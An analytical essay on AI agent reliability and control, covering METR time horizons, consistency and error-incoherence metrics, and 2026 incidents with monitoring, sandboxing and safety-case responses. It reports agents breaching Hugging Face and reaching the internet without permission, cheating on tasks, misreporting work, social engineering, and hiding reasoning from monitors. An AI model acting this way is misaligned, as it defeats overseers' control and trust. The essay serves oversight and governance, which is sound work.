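| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

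Comparisons between models should use a single set of tasks. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, using its older set. Comparing that figure with Mythos Preview's on the newer set gives a sevenfold improvement, but the improvement is less than fourfold when both models are measured on the same tasks.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons has not clearly changed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also describes the two trends as very similar. People who need an 80% success rate are therefore limited to tasks several times shorter than the headline 50% horizon, and this will probably be true of the next model too.

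Reliability on tasks of a fixed length has still improved. Opus 4.5 succeeds on 80% of 49-minute tasks. For Mythos Preview, β is about 0.8, and the curve implies a success rate of about 92% on tasks of that length, so it fails less than half as often.

Many jobs require a much higher success rate than that. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon of Mythos Preview would be its 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/0.8), or about three minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The three-minute figure therefore only illustrates how sharply the horizon may shrink as the required success rate rises.

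A model's reliability also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third. Its results vary from run to run only on the rest. If a predictor could identify the tasks at which GPT-5 always succeeds, people could safely give it much longer tasks than its 80% horizon suggests.

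The time a task takes a human, METR's only input, is an imperfect guide to how hard the task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while tasks longer than 30 minutes got steadily harder with length. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

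The horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if all of METR's human times were too long, or all were too short, by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28. The results are therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what people can hand over to it today.

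The newest models are even harder to measure. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. Metavert also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The first figure is presumably the most relevant to someone who needs the work done, but METR did not consider any of the three robust.

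### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

METR's curve combines all failures into one probability, but Rabanser and colleagues separated them. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and pays refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

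They measured four aspects of reliability:

| Aspect | Test | Result in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task five times | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Break tools, change data formats or reword instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still caused failures |
| Predictability | Compare an agent's stated confidence with its results | Confidence became more accurate on average, but often did not separate successes from failures |
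| Safety | Look for broken rules and judge how serious they were | Fewer broken rules |

The consistency score for one task depends on p, the share of the five attempts that succeeded. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on a task four times out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give 0.04, while five successes or five failures give 1. The final score is the average over all tasks, so two agents with 60% accuracy can score differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task three times out of five scores 0.04.

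These scores can be lower or higher than readers might expect. A success rate of 80% gets a score in the lower half of the scale. An agent whose every result is a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses can't split evenly and sometimes nearly all land the same way.

Consistency remained low in all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. This does not necessarily make the smaller models better, since a model that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. A model's consistency score can fall at first as it begins to succeed at hard tasks.

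Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents usually chose similar kinds of action from one attempt to the next, but in a different order. Where possible, the researchers turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Some variation remains even then, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations. The researchers could not turn the setting off for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, so those models ran with their usual randomness. That may have hidden some of the improvement in newer models.

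After each task, the researchers asked the agent how likely it was to have succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks can be perfectly calibrated by giving 80% every time, which doesn't help its user tell which results to check. Agents' ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models.

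Faulty tests can make agents look worse at judging their own accuracy than they are. An agent that is confident in a correct answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared τ-bench results with and without the faulty tasks, calibration was much better without them.

Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of their violations had mild consequences. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the results, so it may have missed violations that a person would have caught.

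Overall, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. τ-bench's airline tasks take place in a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools, while GAIA's agents must use the open web. This fits the other evidence that narrow, well-defined jobs suit current AI best, but two sets of tasks are too few to show why the results differed. Rabanser and colleagues also ran the models with only one kind of supporting software on each set, and acknowledge that other software might give different results.

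### Whether capability is enough

Unless they are perfectly accurate, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that models will become reliable simply by becoming more accurate, since a model that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time. They reply that this holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep designing harder tasks as models improve.

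The reply understates how much accuracy affects consistency. High accuracy forces consistency up well before accuracy reaches 100%, because the average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average. An agent with an overall accuracy of a therefore has a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. Harder benchmarks are also irrelevant to an airline that needs an agent to handle the same kinds of refunds as last year. If models keep improving at that job, they will become more consistent at it.

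The reply is stronger where people keep giving AI harder work, because someone who uses each new model at the edge of its ability will always see many inconsistent results. Accuracy on a test also does not guarantee that an agent will handle reworded instructions, or that its remaining failures will be mild.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

It also matters whether the remaining failures follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

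error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes. If the right answer is A, a model that always chooses B has only bias, while a model that chooses A, B, C and D about equally often has a good deal of variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if all the error is bias and 1 if all of it is variance.

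Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when the model becomes less erratic. Suppose an old model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a new model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Variance has fallen by 40%, but error-incoherence has risen from 25% to 60% because the consistent part of the error fell faster, from 0.30 to 0.04.

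On a pass-or-fail test, a model's error-incoherence can rise because the model gets better. If a model passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average squared error, which equals p. A model that improves from passing a test 20% of the time to 90% therefore goes from 20% to 90% error-incoherence on that test.

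Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about how a model would behave in situations that matter for safety. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models date from 2025 and are older than the best ones in the reliability study.

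In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more or less reasoning than usual. The longer attempts had a considerably larger share of inconsistent error. They were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so the automatic effect of higher pass rates can't explain the difference.

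Long reasoning may accompany inconsistency without causing it, since a model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. An operator who wants consistent answers therefore has no reason to cut reasoning short, but an unusually long attempt may be worth checking.

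Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, inconsistency also made up a smaller share of the larger models' remaining error. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models of several sizes to copy an optimiser, a procedure that reaches the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models got larger, they improved faster at finding the right point than at following a steady path to it.

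Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones when a task can be repeated. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. The new model in the example has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, so averaging six of its answers would lower the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.05. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

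They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only in part. All their main tasks had a clear right answer, and they believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in a way that mattered for these tasks. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may be a case of this, since cheating is a way to earn a reward without doing the task.

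One type of failure can also account for most of the errors but little of the harm. Suppose that 90 out of 100 failures are random slips that cost €10 each, and the other ten all come from one mistaken aim and cost €10,000 each. The slips then account for less than 1% of the damage.

An AI can behave inconsistently between attempts and still pursue a goal within each one. For example, an AI that cheats skilfully in three attempts out of ten and works honestly in the other seven may be following a careful plan every time it cheats.

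## Does the evidence carry over to advanced AI?

Markets and AI systems have enough in common that people now compare them directly, although a share price cannot plan to mislead anyone. Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by describing the American stock market in terms that could also apply to AI, as a system that performs vast numbers of simple but opaque operations on billions of data points. In this description, the market's answers are useful and sometimes destructive, and critics doubt that anyone can control it.

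The comparison between markets and language models is partly fair, because nobody can explain every price or every answer, and people rely on both. But people can live with an unpredictable market partly because traders can refuse bad deals and exchanges can pause trading or cancel trades, while an AI has comparable safeguards only if somebody builds them.

People have managed to govern markets, breeding programmes and airlines when five conditions held: they could survive failures and correct them, they found problems before the harm grew too large, losses had a limit, the parts failed independently, and the system did not plan against its controller. When a condition was missing, the usual rules stopped working, as in 2008, when banks did not fail independently.

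Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI can meet conditions like these. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to reorganise factories, offices and laws around them. Researchers may invent AI methods quickly, but hospitals and banks adopt them slowly. A system also has to work well on unimportant decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to notice mistakes. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do.

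That distinction is reassuring as long as an AI has only the power people give it, but in July 2026, some AI agents took access that nobody had given them.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. The dates come from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covers the August pause in training, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers the September pause.

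| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, and said so publicly the next day |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold |
| September | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models |
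| Late September | OpenAI dropped the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumed training |

### Surviving failures and learning from them

People survived all of these failures, and OpenAI changed its practices afterwards. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example for those who see AI as a normal technology, because OpenAI found the problem before customers did and dropped the release, much as a carmaker would postpone a model with bad brakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the tests, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It went ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes turned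 to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

In this case, safety and commercial interest aligned, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. The two may conflict when an AI serves its user well at someone else's expense.

The opposing case is about failures that nobody can correct. Suppose that people need n serious failures to learn how to make a technology safe, and that each has a probability u of being beyond correction. The chance of surviving long enough to learn is then

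(1 − u)ⁿ

If airlines had needed 1,000 fatal crashes to become as safe as they are, and each crash had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation, the chance of civilisation surviving would have been only 37%. If ten crashes had been enough, it would have been 99%. Nobody knows how many failures it would take to make AI safe, or how likely each would be to end civilisation. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Hindustan Times reports. This is one expert's judgement, but a risk that high would make trial and error too dangerous a way to learn.

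The value of u probably also rises as AI becomes more capable. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will learn from small failures now how to prevent large ones later. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" and tightened its controls, but another of its models reached the internet in September. That incident was smaller and the company contained it, so OpenAI had learned something, though not enough to prevent a second incident.

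Staged release is meant to make failures happen early, while they are small. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance. Starting with research is important because the July breach happened before any release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the breach. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, adds that a model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it.

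To learn from failures, people also have to hear about them, and reporting is still poor. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But nobody knows how many tasks the AI agents performed. If they performed twice as many in August as in March, the number of incidents per task fell by nearly half. Airlines avoid this problem by counting accidents per million flights.

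The public count may also omit most episodes. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Some of the most useful reports describe near misses. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company thinks the cause might be training that teaches models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a safety measure created a new fault, as the metal plate did in the Fermi 1 reactor.

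### Whether people can react in time

A controller has to correct a problem before it outgrows the available corrections, and in July OpenAI was too slow. It did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the breach of Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. As with the near misses at Reagan Airport, someone had the information, but it did not lead to the right action.

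OpenAI has since set itself much shorter deadlines. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that monitor a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

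Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm grows. If it doubles every six hours, an hour's delay adds about 12%. If it doubles every ten minutes, the same delay multiplies it by 64. The hour also begins only when the monitor detects something, so a problem it misses can continue for weeks.

More sensitive monitors catch more problems but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day, almost all harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them. If each false alarm took half an hour to review, staff would spend about 500 hours a day on them. After seeing so many false alarms, reviewers would be tempted to dismiss new ones quickly. Automated investigators reduce this burden, but OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

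Pausing training slows the AI down so that its controllers can catch up. OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of its work. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before it resumed training.

But OpenAI's own checks had missed some flaws. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

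Pauses in training also differ from trading halts, which stop everyone in a market at once. OpenAI's competitors could keep training, so OpenAI risked falling behind. Zvi suggests that Anthropic could delay its next large release in return, because it had the strongest model at the time. That would help for a few months, but it depends on the leading company's goodwill. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which might eventually let them slow down together.

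Reacting in time would be hardest if AI systems began to design their own successors without people. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that this is not happening today, and that nobody should pursue it until they can do it safely. The company also warns that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or supervise. At that speed, a human-operated pause might come too late, and people would have to rely on automatic controls tested beforehand.

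### Limits on the damage

For now, AI's limited abilities also limit the damage it can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents at all four companies could have started small "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs without authorisation and pursues its own ends, but were too bad at key parts of the process to cause meaningful damage. About four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, so AI's limited abilities may not prevent meaningful damage for long.

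Restricting an agent's permissions is a more lasting way to limit it, if the restriction holds. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and several American banks are reportedly restricting what their agents can access. This should be enough for most office work. An agent that can only edit a copy of a spreadsheet can't do much harm, however strangely it behaves.

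But an agent that gets around the restriction can cause losses far above the planned maximum. Suppose a capable agent has a spending limit of €100 and a one in 10,000 chance of getting past it and causing €10 million of damage. That chance adds €1,000 to the expected loss, ten times the limit. The company using the agent therefore gains more by making the limit harder to break than by lowering it to €50.

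The losses may also fall on people who never agreed to take part. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models under test mistakenly had internet access. In one, the model deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. A developer has less reason to prevent other people's losses than its own, like Hayek's factory owner who pays nothing for the smoke. Safety testers can cause such losses too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents in an outside firm's alignment test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents obtained no private data.

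Reliability thresholds could decide which systems people trust with which permissions. If the largest possible loss from one failure is known, a company can calculate the failure rate it can accept:

acceptable failure rate = acceptable yearly loss / (tasks per year × largest loss per failure)

If a company makes a million payments a year and can lose at most €100 on each, it needs a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 to keep expected losses within €10,000 a year. About 30,000 independent trials without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. That many trials is feasible for payments. If the possible loss per failure has no limit, the same calculation gives an acceptable failure rate of zero, which no number of trials can demonstrate.

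The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway want to put thresholds into law. Their September declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, calls for compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them. But a ban on release would not have prevented the July breach, because the agents were still being tested.

### Many copies of one model

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same faults, so Steinhardt recommends using a variety of models. Variety helps most in checking. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, and a monitor built on a different model misses 5% of these violations. Five violations in 10,000 tasks then go unnoticed. If the monitor is instead a copy of the first model and shares half of its mistakes about what the rule permits, it might miss 50% of the violations, or 50 in 10,000 tasks.

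This will matter more if AI takes over more of the supervision. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve along with its AI. That is an advantage, since people cannot read everything that thousands of agents do. But a hidden fault in the newest model could affect both the agents and the models supervising them.

Using different models helps when one can make up for another's failure, but it can increase risk when any one of them could cause a disaster alone. Five different AIs that each have a 1% chance of causing the disaster have a 4.9% chance in total, assuming independence. A single AI used in all five roles would have the same fault in each, but the total risk might be only 1%.

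Models from different companies are not fully independent, because the companies use similar training methods and tests. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models from both companies used social engineering (manipulating people) to get results. Of the 19 actions it recorded, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If the two models had similar opportunities, the tendency is much stronger in Mythos 5, and using a mixture of models from different companies would give some protection.

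### Systems that plan against their controllers

Most known incidents look like AI bypassing obstacles to finish a task. OpenAI described its agents' actions in July as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. This supports the more hopeful view, because developers can change what they reward, and an AI that only wants a good score has no general reason to oppose them. Models' errors on hard tasks are also inconsistent, which suggests that few current failures come from a stable hidden goal.

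However, the AI's lack of hostility may not make it much easier to control. An AI that treats a safeguard as one more obstacle will look for ways around it, much as an enemy would.

There are also some signs of concealment. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* summarises a November Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models appeared to hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfied their human monitors. The evidence is second-hand, and a confused explanation can look like a dishonest one. But the claim is serious because developers rely heavily on reading what models write as they reason.

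Training can make this worse. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, and it learned to cheat without writing about it. Suppose a model cheats 100 times in a test and its monitor detects 90 cases. The developer then penalises the model in training for cheating that the monitor detects. In the next test, the model cheats 20 times and the monitor detects two. The developer thinks cheating has fallen by 98%, but it has fallen by 80%, and the number of undetected cases has risen from 10 to 18.

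Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. OpenAI's experience in July supports this. It is also a reason to test how well monitors work separately from how often they raise alerts, for example by having a model misbehave and counting how many cases the monitor catches.

### Chaos as a limit on AI

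An AI that planned against people would have to carry out its plan in a world it couldn't fully predict either. In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that this would greatly reduce a superintelligence's advantage. They thought greater intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. Over longer periods everyone has to rely on rules of thumb, they argued, so human leaders assisted by narrower AI systems could compete. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive test scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

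AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) explains what is right about this view. Some stories about AI takeover begin with a remark that slightly changes one person's tone of voice and end, many steps later, in catastrophe. No intelligence could plan such a chain of events, because small errors in its predictions would grow too quickly.

Pinball has the same problem. If each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by ten, a machine that aims a thousand times as precisely as a person can plan only three bounces further ahead.

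The same reasoning may limit how well an AI could manipulate people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says chaotic activity in the brain can make a simulation of a person diverge from the real one in less than a second. If so, an AI could not try out a thousand sentences on an exact copy of someone and pick the one that worked. But salespeople persuade customers without such a simulation, and AI Impacts accepts that the statistics of behaviour may be predictable even where single responses are not.

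AI Impacts nevertheless rejects Barak and Edelman's main conclusion. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system and knowing how to use them can take great skill, though each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. The Swedish data would also make sense if chief executives need charm as well as intelligence, and few people have a lot of both. AI Impacts thinks the gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than many expect, but sees no reason to think it is close to zero.

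It also gives three reasons for caution about its own argument. Proving that a complicated system is chaotic is hard, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant to their aims, and a controller can sometimes choose which pattern a chaotic system follows.

Control theory makes feedback especially important. If a biologist can hold a chaotic insect population steady by measuring it every year, an AI can also pursue a distant goal by acting, observing and correcting, without foreseeing every step. In pinball, as AI Impacts points out, a machine could beat people through faster reactions alone. Unpredictability therefore rules out elaborate plans with no room for correction, but gives people little protection from an AI that gets quick feedback and can recover from some mistakes. People can make it harder for such an AI to succeed by limiting what it can observe and how many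 times it can try.

### Evaluators, auditors and safety cases

If an AI may mislead its developer, and the developer has reasons to overlook bad news, someone else should examine both. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks at the company and can use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They cannot see some information, such as customers' data, and usually cannot see the design of the models. Anthropic can require them to black out passages that fall into a few categories fixed beforehand, but it cannot veto their conclusions. If METR thinks it has had to remove too much, it can say so publicly.

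Evaluators inside the company can examine training, monitoring and the response to warnings, none of which an outsider sees when testing a finished model. This could help with a problem like the one in May, when the warning signs did not reach the right people.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company. He argues that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of experience with them, while six people will struggle to read everything that a leading AI company produces, though he still prefers six to none. Examiners were also working inside large American banks before the 2008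 crisis and did not prevent it, partly because the danger came from losses that many banks shared. Evaluators at one AI company might similarly miss a fault common to all AI companies.

Legislation can make outside scrutiny less dependent on a company's goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside auditors, and how well this works may depend on who chooses and pays them. In Gujarat in India, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. AI auditors would face the same temptation to please a client, and their measurements would be harder to make because an AI, unlike a chimney, might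 behave differently during an inspection.

An auditor also needs a definite claim to examine, which a safety case can provide. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning.

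A simple case might assume that the AI has a 10% chance of attempting something harmful during training, that its isolated environment has a 1% chance of failing to hold it, and that the monitors have a 10% chance of missing the attempt. If these are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is one in 10,000. But an AI that makes the attempt may also be unusually good at defeating the other safeguards. If the environment then fails 20% of the time and the monitors miss half the attempts, the chance is one in 100. Once the argument is written down, reviewers can see that they should challenge the assumption of independence, although they can't tell from the argument alone which figure is right.

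Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI wants to organise that review. Someone who didn't write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

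All these reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, so their vetoes are no substitute for outside review. OpenAI also concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before. An aircraft engineer can test a wing until it breaks and apply the result to thousands of similar wings, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

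The guidelines partly address this by treating a safety case as provisional. If someone finds a new weakness that could invalidate the case, the company is supposed to pause every training run that depends on it. This makes a safety case easier to test than a general promise of safety, provided that the people who find weaknesses can report them and the company does pause.
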